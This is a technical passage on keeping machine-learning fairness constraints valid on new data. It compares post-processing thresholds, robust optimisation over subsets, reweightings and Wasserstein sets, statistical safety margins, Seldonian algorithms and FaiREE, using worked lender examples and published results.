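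Each census task left more than 100,000 records for fitting the thresholds, so sampling error was small. The results may not hold for a lender with a few hundred borrowers, or for images and text, which the researchers did not test. The comparison also measured accuracy at a given test disparity, not how far each method exceeds its own target.

### Disparity on fitting data and on test data

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, report disparities on both the fitting data and the test data. A group's operating characteristics are its true and false positive rates. Their method first calculates which pairs of rates each group could reach by moving its threshold or choosing randomly between two thresholds. It then finds the most accurate combination that meets all the fairness limits, and builds a classifier with those rates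 while randomly changing as few decisions as possible.

The experiments used 30 per cent of the data to train a small neural network, 35 per cent to fit the correction and the rest to test it, with 50 random seeds. At a limit of 0.05, they constrained selection rates, true and false positive rates, and predictive parity at once. At 0.10, they constrained true positive rates, predictive parity and false omission rates. ACSIncome is a census income task. The table gives averages and standard deviations for one version of the method.

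| Dataset and groups | Limit | Measure | Fitting data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, two racial groups | 0.05 | Selection rate | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.05 ± 0.03 |
| COMPAS, two racial groups | 0.05 | Predictive parity | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.07 ± 0.04 |
| ACSIncome, sex | 0.05 | Predictive parity | 0.05 ± 0.00 | 0.05 ± 0.00 |
| ACSIncome, five racial groups | 0.05 | Predictive parity | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.07 ± 0.03 |
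| COMPAS, two racial groups | 0.10 | True positive rate | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.12 ± 0.03 |
| ACSIncome, five racial groups | 0.10 | True positive rate | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.11 ± 0.01 |

The average disparity rose by at most 0.02 from fitting data to test data. It did not rise for men and women in ACSIncome, where both groups are very large, but it rose for the five racial groups in the same dataset, probably because some of those groups are much smaller.

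Individual runs were less reliable than the averages. Jiang and Dobriban count a limit as met if the average is within two standard deviations of it, so noisier results pass more easily. If the COMPAS results for predictive parity were normally distributed, about seven in ten runs would have exceeded 0.05. Sampling error explains much of the spread. The COMPAS fitting and test sets had about 1,850 people each, and errors in both would give the selection rate difference a standard deviation of roughly 0.03.

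Meeting several limits at once lowered accuracy from 0.68 to 0.61 on COMPAS and from 0.79 to 0.69 on ACSIncome with five groups. A simpler correction that limited only selection rates kept accuracy at 0.67 and 0.78, with a test disparity of 0.06 on both datasets. Fairness measures without a limit could also get much worse. In the ACSIncome experiment with a limit of 0.10 and five groups, the difference in selection rates, which had no limit, doubled from 0.24 to 0.48.

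### A guarantee that does not depend on the base model

Regression models, which predict a number instead of a class, can also be corrected after training. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, require the distributions of predictions for each group to match only at chosen points. A rule might require half of each group to have a predicted income below a certain figure, for example. Their method trains an ordinary regression model, then uses a separate sample of people to fit one adjustment for each group at each point. The sample doesn't have to include outcomes, so a lender could use recent applicants without waiting to see who repays.

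For each group and point, the violation is the distance between the actual share of people below the point and the required share. The researchers prove that the largest violation is, on average, at most:

C × ( 1/√N + K²/N ),

where K is the number of different values a prediction can take. The constant C depends on the groups, including the population share of the smallest one. The quality of the original model does not enter the bound, so a poor model makes the corrected predictions inaccurate without weakening the fairness guarantee. Two groups can miss the required share in opposite directions, so the disparity between them can be up to twice the violation.

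The bound requires a large sample or a coarse set of predictions. Charpentier and colleagues generally use K = 201, which makes K² about 40,000. Their experiment on Communities and Crime used a fifth of the 1,994 communities, or about 400, for the adjustments. If K was 201 there too, K²/N was about 100, and the theorem guarantees nothing for that experiment.

### Apparent failures in eight evaluations

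Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested Fairlearn's threshold tool in eight evaluations using seven independent data sources. In the 14 combinations of model and dataset that started with a selection rate difference above 0.20, the tool reduced the difference in nine and increased it in five. Narla then repeated the measurements with two separate checks, one leaving out groups with fewer than 30 test records and the other fitting the thresholds on data not used to train the model. The table shows the five failures and one more from a model with a smaller initial difference.

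| Dataset and model | Original result | Check | Result with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | Small groups left out | 0.385 → 0.187 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | Small groups left out | 0.202 → 0.163 |
| Census income, logistic regression | 0.301 → 0.348 | Small groups left out | 0.301 → 0.114 |
| Census income, boosted trees | 0.302 → 0.373 | Small groups left out | 0.302 → 0.078 |
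| Student grades, random forest | 0.235 → 0.363 | Held-out thresholds | 0.235 → 0.007 |
| Medical expenditure, random forest | 0.089 → 0.253 | Held-out thresholds | 0.086 → 0.037 |

The COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A single decision could move the Native American selection rate from 0 to 1, which could also change the highest or lowest rate in the comparison. Leaving out such small groups makes the measurement more stable, but it then doesn't show how the model treats the people in them. Even without these groups, the corrected disparities remained above 0.15, although the tool aimed for exact parity.

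The random forests failed for a different reason. Narla had originally fitted the thresholds on the training data, which the forests classified almost perfectly, so their scores for those people were a poor guide to their scores for anyone else. Fitting the thresholds on held-out data helped the forests a great deal, but improved logistic regression and boosted trees less. The figure of 0.007 is also partly due to luck, because with about 80 students in the test set, the standard error would be about 0.11.

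The correction also increased the disparity in three of four cases that started below 0.05. In agricultural lending, for example, the disparity rose from 0.009 to 0.031 with boosted trees. However, some of the increase may come from a change in the model's objective. The tool maximised balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people who default and people who repay, and the share of borrowers predicted to default rose from about 2 per cent to between 16 and 19 per cent. When a model predicts default for almost nobody, its selection rates cannot differ much between groups. Narla did not test the new objective without a fairness constraint.

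### Using group membership and chance

Group-specific thresholds require the decision-maker to know each applicant's group and use it in the decision. In the lender's example, an applicant with a score of 0.47 would get a loan in group 1 but not in group 0. Such differences in treatment can be unlawful. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Privacy rules may also prevent an organisation from collecting data on applicants' groups.

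Some corrections do not use group membership when making decisions. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, estimate from each person's other features how likely that person is to belong to each group. They then calculate a bias score by dividing the effect that reversing a decision would have on the disparity by the model's confidence in that decision. Confidence is twice the estimated probability that the decision is correct, minus 1. Suppose two groups are equally large, the model favours group 0, and an approved applicant has an 80 per cent chance of belonging to it. Reversing the approval has an effect of 0.8/0.5 − 0.2/0.5 = 1.2, which is then divided by the model's confidence to give the bias score.

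| Probability of repayment | Confidence | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.5 |

The method reverses decisions whose scores exceed a fitted threshold. Enforcing demographic parity or equal opportunity takes one fitted threshold, and enforcing equalised odds takes two fitted numbers. On Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, the method was competitive with methods that use group membership. But the developer still needs group data to build the correction, and a second model to estimate group membership.

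Another drawback of random corrections is that two applicants with the same features and group can receive different decisions. Jiang and Dobriban's method changed about 6 per cent of decisions at random on COMPAS and 3 per cent on ACSIncome with five groups. Repeating an audit can also produce different results. Narla's results varied between otherwise identical runs until he also fixed the random seed that the threshold tool uses when making decisions.

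Allowing some disparity can remove the need for random decisions. Cruz and Hardt give an example in which exact equalised odds requires them but a limit of 0.05 does not. The same is true of the lender, who can meet that limit with fixed thresholds of 0.50 and 0.45. Those thresholds leave no margin on the fitting data, so the lender would still need a stricter target or a distribution-free test before relying on them to meet the limit for new applicants.

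## Enforcing the limit on many versions of the training data

With thresholds of 0.50 and 0.45, the lender's true positive rates differ by exactly 0.05, which is the limit. If the 300 past borrowers had included one fewer person from group 0 who repaid but whom the model refuses, the same thresholds would have given a difference of 80/99 − 30/40, or 0.058, which exceeds the limit. A developer can guard against this by requiring the limit to hold on many slightly different versions of the data. Unlike a penalty on model size, which makes retrained models more alike, this requirement directly restricts the difference in true positive rates.

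The idea comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for the worst case over a set of data distributions near the observed one. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the observed distribution P. The robust version minimises the largest average loss on any distribution Q in a set B(P) around it. For a fairness limit, the same change gives:

minimise error(θ), subject to D(θ, Q) ≤ ε for every Q in B(P),

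where D(θ, Q) is the classifier's disparity on Q. If the set contains only P, this is the ordinary constrained problem. Enlarging the set can only raise the worst disparity, so the constraint gets stricter.

If the set included the population, any model that satisfied the constraint would have a population disparity of at most ε, however many models the procedure had tried. It is hard to choose a set that is large enough to include the population but small enough that a useful model can still satisfy the constraint.

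### Removing the worst few records

In *Improving Fairness Generalization Through a Sample-Robust Optimization Method*, Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues (2022) build the set from subsets of the training data. They measure how far a subset is from the full data by the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of records in either collection that are in both. A subset that leaves out k of n records is at a distance of k/n. For the lender, a distance of 0.01 covers the roughly 4.5 million subsets that leave out at most three borrowers.

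Nobody has to check them one by one, because a disparity depends only on counts. For a true positive rate, let Xₐ be the number of people in group a who repaid and Sₐ the number of them whom the model approves. An integer program then chooses the whole numbers of approved people (xₐ) and refused people (yₐ) to remove from each group:

minimise x₀ + y₀ + x₁ + y₁,

subject to |(S₀ − x₀)/(X₀ − x₀ − y₀) − (S₁ − x₁)/(X₁ − x₁ − y₁)| > ε.

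At least one person must remain in each group. The smallest total, divided by the number of records, is the model's sample-robustness. A solver finds it in a fraction of a second using only the model's decisions and the recorded groups and outcomes.

Lowering group 1's threshold to 0.40 achieves exact equal opportunity on the lender's 300 borrowers. The table shows what happens when the program removes group 1 borrowers who repaid but whom the model refuses.

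| People removed | True positive rate, group 0 | True positive rate, group 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80/100 = 0.800 | 32/40 = 0.800 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 32/39 = 0.821 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 32/38 = 0.842 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 32/37 = 0.865 | 0.065 |

Removing three of the 300 examples can break a limit of 0.05, but removing two never does, so the sample-robustness is 3/300, or 0.01. At the thresholds of 0.50 and 0.45, it is only 1/300.

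A simpler check removes one record at a time, always the one that raises the disparity most. This greedy check can miss the smallest set of removals that breaks the limit. If the model approved 81 of the 100 people in group 0, the check would keep widening that group's small lead and take five removals to break the limit. Removing three refused people from group 1 would reverse the lead and break the limit. In Aïvodji and colleagues' tests, the greedy check found the exact answer 78 per cent of the time. In the other cases it overstated robustness by about 36 per cent on average.

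Most useful models fail on some subsets. In the lender's example, removing the 20 refused people from group 0 and the 32 approved people from group 1 would leave true positive rates of 1 and 0. Aïvodji and colleagues prove that a model meets a demographic parity limit on every subset only if it gives everyone the same decision. For equal opportunity, it has to approve everyone with a favourable outcome or none of them. Some of their rule lists met the equal opportunity condition and were still more accurate than a model that gives everyone the same decision. In most cases, a developer has to choose a limited distance, and a suitable value depends on the dataset, the groups, the measure and the limit.

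### Training with the exact measure

The researchers added the integer program to FairCORELS, an algorithm that searches for the most accurate rule list within a fairness limit. A rule list is an ordered series of if–then rules. To save time, they ran the integer program only when a rule list was about to become the best so far. They raised the required robustness step by step, retraining each time, until only perfectly robust models remained.

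Experiments used Adult, COMPAS, a bank marketing dataset and a credit card default dataset, with five-fold cross-validation. With a demographic parity limit of 0.01, the most robust rule list that still distinguished between people met the limit on test data, but had much lower training accuracy. Stopping earlier, once a rule list met the limit on validation data, usually took fewer rounds. The resulting models came closer to the limit on test data than ordinary models did, but some still exceeded it.

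### Random subsets as a cheaper substitute

The exact method has to retrain many times, and its robustness measure has no gradient, so it does not suit neural networks. Aïvodji and colleagues therefore propose a version that needs less computation but has no formal guarantee. Before training, they draw random subsets of the data, each defined by a list of zeros and ones called a mask. They then enforce the limit on each subset as well as on the full data.

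The method's effect on a fixed model is easy to estimate if each mask keeps about half the records. Let σ²/n be the sampling variance of a rate measured on the full data. The rate on a random half deviates from the full-data rate with variance σ²(2/n − 1/n) = σ²/n, so the disparity on each subset typically differs from the full-data disparity by about one standard error. The largest upward deviation averages about 1.5 standard errors with 10 masks, 2.0 with 30 and 2.2 with 50.

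To pass on 30 random halves, a model therefore needs a margin of about two standard errors on the full data, which is automatically wider for small groups. For the lender's thresholds of 0.50 and 0.45, the margin would be about 0.16, three times the limit. With so few borrowers, those thresholds would have almost no chance of passing. A flexible model could also fit the particular halves drawn, which would leave less protection on new data.

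The researchers tested FairCORELS at 147 fairness limits with 0, 10 and 30 masks. When the limit was tight, rule lists trained without masks met it on the training data but had much higher disparities on the test data. Using masks narrowed this gap. It also improved the trade-off between error and disparity on the test data, though it worsened that trade-off on the training data.

### Masks compared with separate validation data

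Aïvodji and colleagues also compared masks with Cotter and colleagues' two-dataset method. They trained neural networks with one hidden layer of 50 units and averaged 100 runs. For Adult and COMPAS, they kept Cotter and colleagues' limits on selection rates and true positive rates. The other two constraints were:

- Bank marketing: the false positive rate in each of four age groups is no higher than the overall rate.
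- Credit default: each group's true positive rate is at least 50 per cent. This is a minimum for each group, not a limit on disparity.

The table shows the results with the standard Lagrangian. A violation of zero or less means the model meets every constraint. For the two-dataset method, the training violation comes from the validation part of the data.

| Dataset | Method | Training violation | Test violation | Test error |
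|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | One dataset | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.155 |
| Adult | Two datasets | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.157 |
| Adult | 50 masks | −0.002 | −0.003 | 0.157 |
| COMPAS | One dataset | −0.003 | 0.025 | 0.328 |
| COMPAS | Two datasets | −0.002 | 0.001 | 0.352 |
| COMPAS | 50 masks | −0.011 | −0.012 | 0.322 |
| Bank marketing | One dataset | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.099 |
| Bank marketing | Two datasets | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.105 |
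| Bank marketing | 50 masks | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.117 |
| Credit default | One dataset | −0.002 | 0.030 | 0.193 |
| Credit default | Two datasets | −0.001 | 0.011 | 0.204 |
| Credit default | 50 masks | −0.041 | −0.005 | 0.205 |

Masks gave the lowest test violation on all four datasets, but the reasons apparently differed between datasets. On COMPAS, masks raised the training error from 0.264 to 0.310 while slightly lowering the test error, which suggests that the network overfitted less. The two-dataset method had a higher test error on COMPAS, as it did in its original tests.

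On the credit default data, the violation rose by 0.036 from training to test data with masks and by 0.032 without them, so masks did not narrow the gap. They produced a wider margin in training, which a developer might also get by tightening the limit.

The bank marketing result is less useful than it looks. About 11.7 per cent of clients in that dataset accepted the bank's offer, so a model that predicted "no" for everyone would also have an error of 0.117. It would have no false positives in any group and satisfy the constraint exactly. The trained networks may have come close to this trivial solution.

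How well the method works also depends on the optimiser. Four groups and 50 masks produce 204 constraints, and the masks helped less when the optimiser was the proxy-Lagrangian. On the credit default data, the test violation with that optimiser was 0.035 with or without masks.

### Requiring fairness under every reweighting

Removing a record is the same as setting its weight to zero. Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, allow any non-negative weights that add up to 1. They were responding to an experiment on COMPAS in which an existing method produced a classifier with a demographic parity difference of at most 0.02. On a reweighted version of the data, the difference was at least 0.2, even though each feature's distribution looked almost the same.

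Their method minimises the worst weighted loss while requiring the limit to hold under all weights. It consists of one game inside another:

1. In the outer game, an opponent shifts weight towards records with a high loss.
2. For those weights, the learner in the inner game looks for a classifier with a low weighted loss.
3. A second opponent looks for the weights under which that classifier has the largest disparity. This becomes a linear program once the opponent fixes each group's total weight, so the opponent tries a grid of totals.
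4. If the worst disparity exceeds the target, the opponent adds a penalty for it, and the learner retrains with new costs for each decision, as in the reductions approach.
5. The inner game returns a random mixture of its classifiers, and the outer game mixes the results of its own rounds.

Mandal and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds of the inner game, the disparity is at most 2ε under every set of weights. They also state that the loss is close to that of the best available classifier, but their proof compares it only with the loss of the best classifier that satisfies the constraint, which may be much less accurate.

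The constraint is extremely strict because an opponent can put all the weight on one person from each group, so the limit applies to every such pair. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the classifier approves one member of group 0 with probability 0.90. It must then approve everyone in group 1 with probability at least 0.85, and therefore everyone in group 0 with probability at least 0.80, so it barely distinguishes between applicants. *On the Fairness Road* (Grari, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem with its own robust method, ROAD. Without any restriction on the shape of the weights, training ended with a model that gave everyone the same prediction.

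Mandal and colleagues did not enforce the constraint that fully in their experiments. Their proof uses 36n/ε² rounds, which is nearly 19 million for a target of 0.05 and their largest training set of about 1,300 records. They ran 5 rounds for demographic parity and 10 for equalised odds. Their classifiers could therefore remain useful, but the guarantee does not cover them.

The tests used logistic regression on four datasets of about 2,000 records each, with five random splits. To measure robustness, the researchers let each record's weight vary between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ times its normal value while keeping each group's total weight fixed. A selection rate r can then move by at most ρ times the smaller of r and 1 − r. With ρ = 0.1, the lender's rates of 0.50 and 0.37 could become 0.55 and 0.333, which would raise the difference from 0.13 to 0.217. On most datasets, disparity grew more slowly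 with ρ for the robust classifier than for the other fair classifiers.

The results on ordinary test data matter more for the target-to-test gap, and they were less encouraging. The fairness violation was mostly comparable to that of existing methods, while accuracy was lower by at most 5 to 10 per cent. Each test set had about 400 people, so if the groups were equal in size and both had selection rates of 0.30, the difference between their rates would have a standard error of about 0.05. A small improvement could easily go undetected in five splits, but the results give no evidence that sacrificing accuracy reduced disparity in the same population.

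### Wasserstein sets and certificates

Subsets and reweightings contain only people who are already in the data, while a Wasserstein set also includes people with slightly different features. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average change in people's features that would turn one distribution into the other. If two groups of applicants are identical except that everyone in the second earns $1,000 more, the distance between them is $1,000 of income.

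*From Fragile to Certified* uses such sets to calculate a worst-case disparity. It lets features change but keeps each person's group and outcome fixed. In the simplest version, nobody can move further than δ, so the only decisions that can change are those for people within δ of the decision boundary. The largest possible value of SR₀ − SR₁ is then the sum of:

- the measured difference,
- the share of group 0 whom the model refuses but who are within δ of approval, and
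- the share of group 1 whom the model approves but who are within δ of refusal.

If the lender's classifier had 6 of 200 people in the second category and 4 of 100 in the third, the worst case would be 0.13 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.20.

Another version limits the average movement, so some people can move further if others don't move. The algorithm ranks people by how much reversing their decision would raise the disparity per unit of distance moved, then reverses decisions in that order until the average movement reaches the limit. Reversing one decision changes the lender's disparity by 0.01 in group 1 and by 0.005 in group 0, so the algorithm would choose members of group 1 first when distances from the boundary are equal. The slow step is calculating each person's distance to a curved boundary.

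The paper also proves a certificate for finite samples. If N is large enough and δ is greater than α/√N, then with high probability the worst-case disparity around the sample is at least as large as the population disparity. This holds for all parameter values at once, so it covers a model trained on the same data. To get a usable δ from the theorem, a developer needs a value for the constant α, which depends on the number of parameters, their range and the confidence level. A second result limits how pessimistic the certificate can be. With high probability, the certificate is no larger than the worst-case disparity within a radius of δ + α/√N around the population.

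In one experiment, the researchers drew 1,000 records from a dataset of home-equity credit applications, trained a support vector machine and calculated its worst-case disparity. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the worst case was usually higher than the disparity on the full dataset. Because they had set δ to 0.01 in advance, the experiment supports the general approach but does not test whether the theorem gives a practical radius.

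Certification is harder when one group is small. Under a simple sufficient condition, the measured disparity plus a margin must not exceed the limit. The margin is the share of people within δ of the boundary divided by the smaller group's share of the population. If 1 per cent of people are that close and the smaller group makes up 10 per cent of the population, the margin is 0.10, twice a limit of 0.05.

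### Choosing a set for the same population or a changed one

When the test data come from the same population, the set of versions only needs to cover likely sampling errors, which shrink with the square root of the sample size. The lender's selection rate difference has a standard error of 0.060, and reweighting each record by up to about 7 per cent could shift the difference by that much. With 30,000 borrowers, the standard error would be 0.006, and reweighting by up to about 0.7 per cent would be enough. A developer who kept the 7 per cent range would be guarding against shifts of ten standard errors, and would probably lose accuracy as a result.

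Another reason to use a larger set is that the training data may not represent the population. Suppose the lender's files contain half of all urban applicants but only a quarter of rural ones. Each rural record should then count twice as much as an urban one. Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, allow for errors in estimating these fractions by letting each person's probability of being in the data vary within a range. They train the model using the probabilities that produce the highest loss. But they consider only probabilities under which the model meets the fairness limit, so the model may exceed the limit under other probabilities in the range.

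| Set | What it protects against | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Subsets (Aïvodji and colleagues) | A few records deciding whether the model passes | People unlike any in the data |
| Reweightings (Mandal and colleagues) | A different mix of the same kinds of people | People unlike any in the data |
| Wasserstein set (*From Fragile to Certified*) | Small changes or errors in people's features | Changes in the shares of groups and outcomes |
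| Selection probabilities (Du and Wu) | Data that over-represent some kinds of people | Kinds of people with no chance of being in the data |

In *Dr. FERMI*, Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023) measured how much a robust method helps when the population changes. They trained models on census data from California to predict high incomes, with four groups defined by race and gender. Every method had an equal opportunity violation of 0.02 on the training data. They then tested the models on data from 50 states and averaged the results.

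| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fairness penalty | 73.8% | 70.2% | 0.051 |
| Robust fairness penalty | 73.1% | 69.7% | 0.035 |
| Robust fairness penalty and robust loss | 73.8% | 70.3% | 0.043 |

The robust penalty halved the average rise in disparity, from 0.031 to 0.015, but lowered test accuracy by half a percentage point. Making the loss robust as well restored the accuracy but lost about half of the fairness improvement. Even the lowest average disparity was well above 0.02, and some of the 50 states could have much larger disparities than the average.

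The robust penalty in the second row is the worst case over the set, (√T + r)², where T measures how strongly decisions depend on group and r is the size of the set. Because this penalty increases with T, training with it can produce the same models as training with the ordinary penalty at a larger weight. Some of the measured advantage may therefore come from how the researchers tuned each method.

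Grari and colleagues tested ROAD, which gives more weight to people for whom the model's predictions reveal the most about their group, but keeps each group's total weight fixed and penalises extreme weights. They trained models on the Adult data from 1994 and tested them on census data from 1994, 2014 and 2015. They compared ROAD with other methods, including Aïvodji and colleagues' robust rule lists. On the 1994 test data, most methods offered similar trade-offs between accuracy and equalised odds, and a competing method was slightly ahead. ROAD was clearly better only on the data from 2014 and 2015.

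## Safety margins and statistical tests before release

Training on worst-case sets leaves a margin below the fairness limit. A simpler way to create one is to train to a stricter target, such as 0.03 when the limit is 0.05. But a guessed margin doesn't guarantee that the model will meet the limit on new data, and a wider margin than necessary reduces accuracy. The developer can check whether the margin was wide enough by testing the finished model on reserved data before releasing it.

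### How wide the margin has to be

The developer assumes that the model exceeds the limit and releases it only if the data make that unlikely. For the lender's 2,000 test cases and a limit of 0.05, a one-sided 95 per cent test works as follows:

1. The difference in selection rates has a standard error of 0.024.
2. If the population disparity were exactly 0.05, the measured disparity would be more than 1.645 standard errors lower in only 5 per cent of test sets.
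3. The margin is therefore 1.645 × 0.024, or about 0.039.
4. The model passes if its measured disparity is at most about 0.011.

With ten times as much data, the standard error is 0.0075 and the model passes if its measured disparity is about 0.038 or less. The rule also works for the absolute disparity, because a model can exceed the limit in only one direction at a time.

For true positive rates, the standard error on the 2,000 cases is 0.057 and the margin is 0.093. The margin is larger than the limit, so no model can pass, even with a measured disparity of zero. The lender would need about 7,000 cases for a model with zero measured disparity to pass.

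The training target must also be below the pass mark. With 20,000 test cases, a model whose population disparity is 0.038 fails about half the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing, a model needs a population disparity of about 0.031 or lower.

### Why the test needs fresh data

Training selects models that look fair on the training data, so passing a fairness test on those data is weak evidence that a model will be fair on new data. In an extreme example from *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, da Silva and colleagues fitted one linear regression to five people from group A and another to five from group B. Least squares makes the average prediction error zero in each training group, so the disparity between the groups' average errors was exactly zero on the training data. Over 1,000 repetitions, the true disparity averaged 0.42 points on the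 example's aptitude scale.

Testing several models on the same reserved data makes a false pass more likely, as with the 20 candidate models described earlier. If ten models are just above the limit and their measurement errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single model. If a developer adjusts a model that failed and tests it again, it counts as another candidate.

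A simple correction for multiple tests is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With ten tests, each may pass a bad model only 0.5 per cent of the time. This lowers the pass mark from 0.038 to 0.031 on 20,000 cases, and on 2,000 cases no model could pass.

### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas and colleagues build the test into the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*, and require that:

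Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here a(D) is the model that algorithm a returns when it receives data D, g is positive if the model behaves unacceptably, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The lender could use g = |SR₀ − SR₁| − 0.05 and δ = 0.05. The algorithm then takes four steps:

1. It divides the data into candidate data and safety data.
2. It uses the candidate data to choose one model that should be accurate and likely to pass the test. It can take the form of the test into account but must not use the safety data.
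3. It calculates an upper confidence bound on g from the safety data.
4. It returns the model if the bound is at most zero, and otherwise returns "no solution found".

The safety data must not have been used to train any part of the model. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial J* warns that if a developer retrains only a small final part of a network, records used to train the full network cannot serve as safety data.

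The software calculates a confidence interval for each group's rate and combines the intervals so that users can write their own definitions of fairness, according to *Advanced Topics*, a University of Massachusetts tutorial. The upper bound on the difference between two groups' rates is the top of one interval minus the bottom of the other. This is stricter than testing the difference directly. The table assumes selection rates near 0.30 and allows each interval a 2.5 per cent chance of missing the true rate.

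| Test | Highest disparity that passes, 2,000 cases | Highest disparity that passes, 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Direct test of the difference | 0.011 | 0.038 |
| Two intervals, normal approximation | None | 0.027 |
| Two intervals, Hoeffding's inequality | None | 0.017 |

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any sample size. Thomas and colleagues use the term "quasi-Seldonian" for algorithms whose guarantees are only approximate because they rely on methods such as the normal approximation.

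The guarantee covers the whole procedure, including the times it refuses to return a model. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) counts "no solution found" as fair and notes that an algorithm could meet the requirement by always refusing. So δ = 0.05 does not mean that 95 per cent of released models meet the limit. Suppose half of a lender's candidate models are perfectly fair and half are just over the limit. With 2,000 cases, the direct test passes 36 per cent of the fair models and slightly under 5 per cent of the others, so about one in nine released models exceeds the limit.

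### Student grades and the amount of data

Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithms on records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The task was to predict from nine entrance exam scores whether a student's grade average would be above 3.0, with men and women as the groups. They compared a Seldonian and a quasi-Seldonian classifier with Fairlearn and the covariance constraint, running 250 trials for each amount of data. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E*, a later repetition of the experiment, lists the five limits, which the researchers enforced one at a time with δ = 0.05:

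- a selection rate ratio of at least 0.80
- a difference in selection rates of at most 0.20
- a difference in false negative rates of at most 0.20
- a difference in false positive rates of at most 0.20
- differences in false negative and false positive rates that add up to at most 0.35

Only the two new classifiers reliably met all five limits. With little data they often returned no solution, but with more data they returned one without a significant loss of accuracy. Fairlearn and the covariance constraint always returned a model, but each violated at least one limit.

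The repeated experiment used a quasi-Seldonian logistic regression and a newer version of Fairlearn, with 50 trials for each amount of data. The quasi-Seldonian method again needed the most data to return a solution and reach its best accuracy, but it never violated a limit. Fairlearn was close to its best accuracy with almost any amount of data, but it had a high probability of violating the ratio limit at most sample sizes.

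After fifty trials without a violation, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6 per cent. Calculating a failure rate also requires the true disparity, which the developers of the Seldonian Toolkit suggest approximating by resampling the dataset. Most of the limits were also loose. A model with no disparity would need about 16 times as much safety data to have the same chance of passing at a limit of 0.05 as at a limit of 0.20.

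According to *Conformal Policy Control*, a 2026 paper on a related form of risk control, a Seldonian algorithm also cannot regulate a model that somebody else has trained, though it can certify the models it returns.

### Thresholds with a distribution-free guarantee

Other methods start from any trained model that produces scores and correct its decisions afterwards. Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, choose group thresholds with a guarantee that holds for every distribution of scores. For equal opportunity, the method works as follows:

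1. Score a reserved set of people, and sort the scores of those who repaid separately for each group.
2. For each pair of thresholds from these lists, calculate the probability that the population true positive rates differ by more than the limit.
3. Keep the pairs for which this probability is at most δ.
4. Of these, choose the pair with the lowest estimated error rate.

The probability in step 2 depends only on the scores' ranks. If a threshold is the 20th lowest of 100 continuous scores, the share of the population scoring below it follows a known beta distribution with mean 20/101.

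Some pair of thresholds is certain to qualify if at least ln(δ/2)/ln(1 − ε) people in each group repaid, where ε is the limit. With δ and ε both at 0.05, the minimum is 72, and the lender's table has only 40 in group 1. Even 72 people would not guarantee a useful classifier, because the pair that gives this minimum sets each threshold at the group's highest score and so approves almost nobody. For thresholds that approve 80 per cent of those who would repay, the lender would need about 490 people who repaid in each group. Equalised odds raises the minimum from 72 to 86 people, and requires that many in every combination of group and outcome.

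Li and colleagues compared FaiREE with FairBayes, which also sets a separate threshold for each group but does not account for finite samples. The table gives the average test disparity in true positive rates, with the 95th percentile across repetitions in brackets. The two synthetic datasets had 1,000 records each.

| Data | Limit | FairBayes disparity | FairBayes accuracy | FaiREE disparity | FaiREE accuracy |
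|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, model 1 | 0.08 | 0.117 (0.265) | 66.3% | 0.028 (0.073) | 62.1% |
| Synthetic, model 1 | 0.16 | 0.170 (0.316) | 64.6% | 0.063 (0.157) | 66.9% |
| Synthetic, model 2 | 0.08 | 0.251 (0.676) | 60.6% | 0.027 (0.075) | 59.5% |
| Adult | 0.07 | 0.107 (0.140) | 84.7% | 0.034 (0.065) | 84.5% |
| Adult | 0.14 | 0.104 (0.153) | 84.7% | 0.066 (0.124) | 84.7% |

FaiREE stayed within the limit in at least 95 per cent of repetitions and usually lost little accuracy. But at the strictest limit on the Adult dataset, the accuracy of the equalised odds version fell to 51.2 per cent, while predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 75 per cent of the time.

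Choosing the most accurate pair is another form of repeated testing. Li and colleagues' theorem covers the final choice by dividing δ by the number of candidate pairs. With 500 pairs, each could have a failure probability of at most 0.0001, and the minimum group size would rise from 72 to 194. The 95th percentiles in the table are close to the limits, which suggests the experiments did not apply this stricter requirement.

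### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Hou and Zhang (2024) analyse the trade-off in using a margin in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*. Their method also corrects a trained model, but searches over a single number, λ, that sets the strength of the correction. It picks the weakest correction that brings the disparity on reserved data down to the limit minus a margin. With this correction, the population disparity is within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. The margin shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of people in each group.

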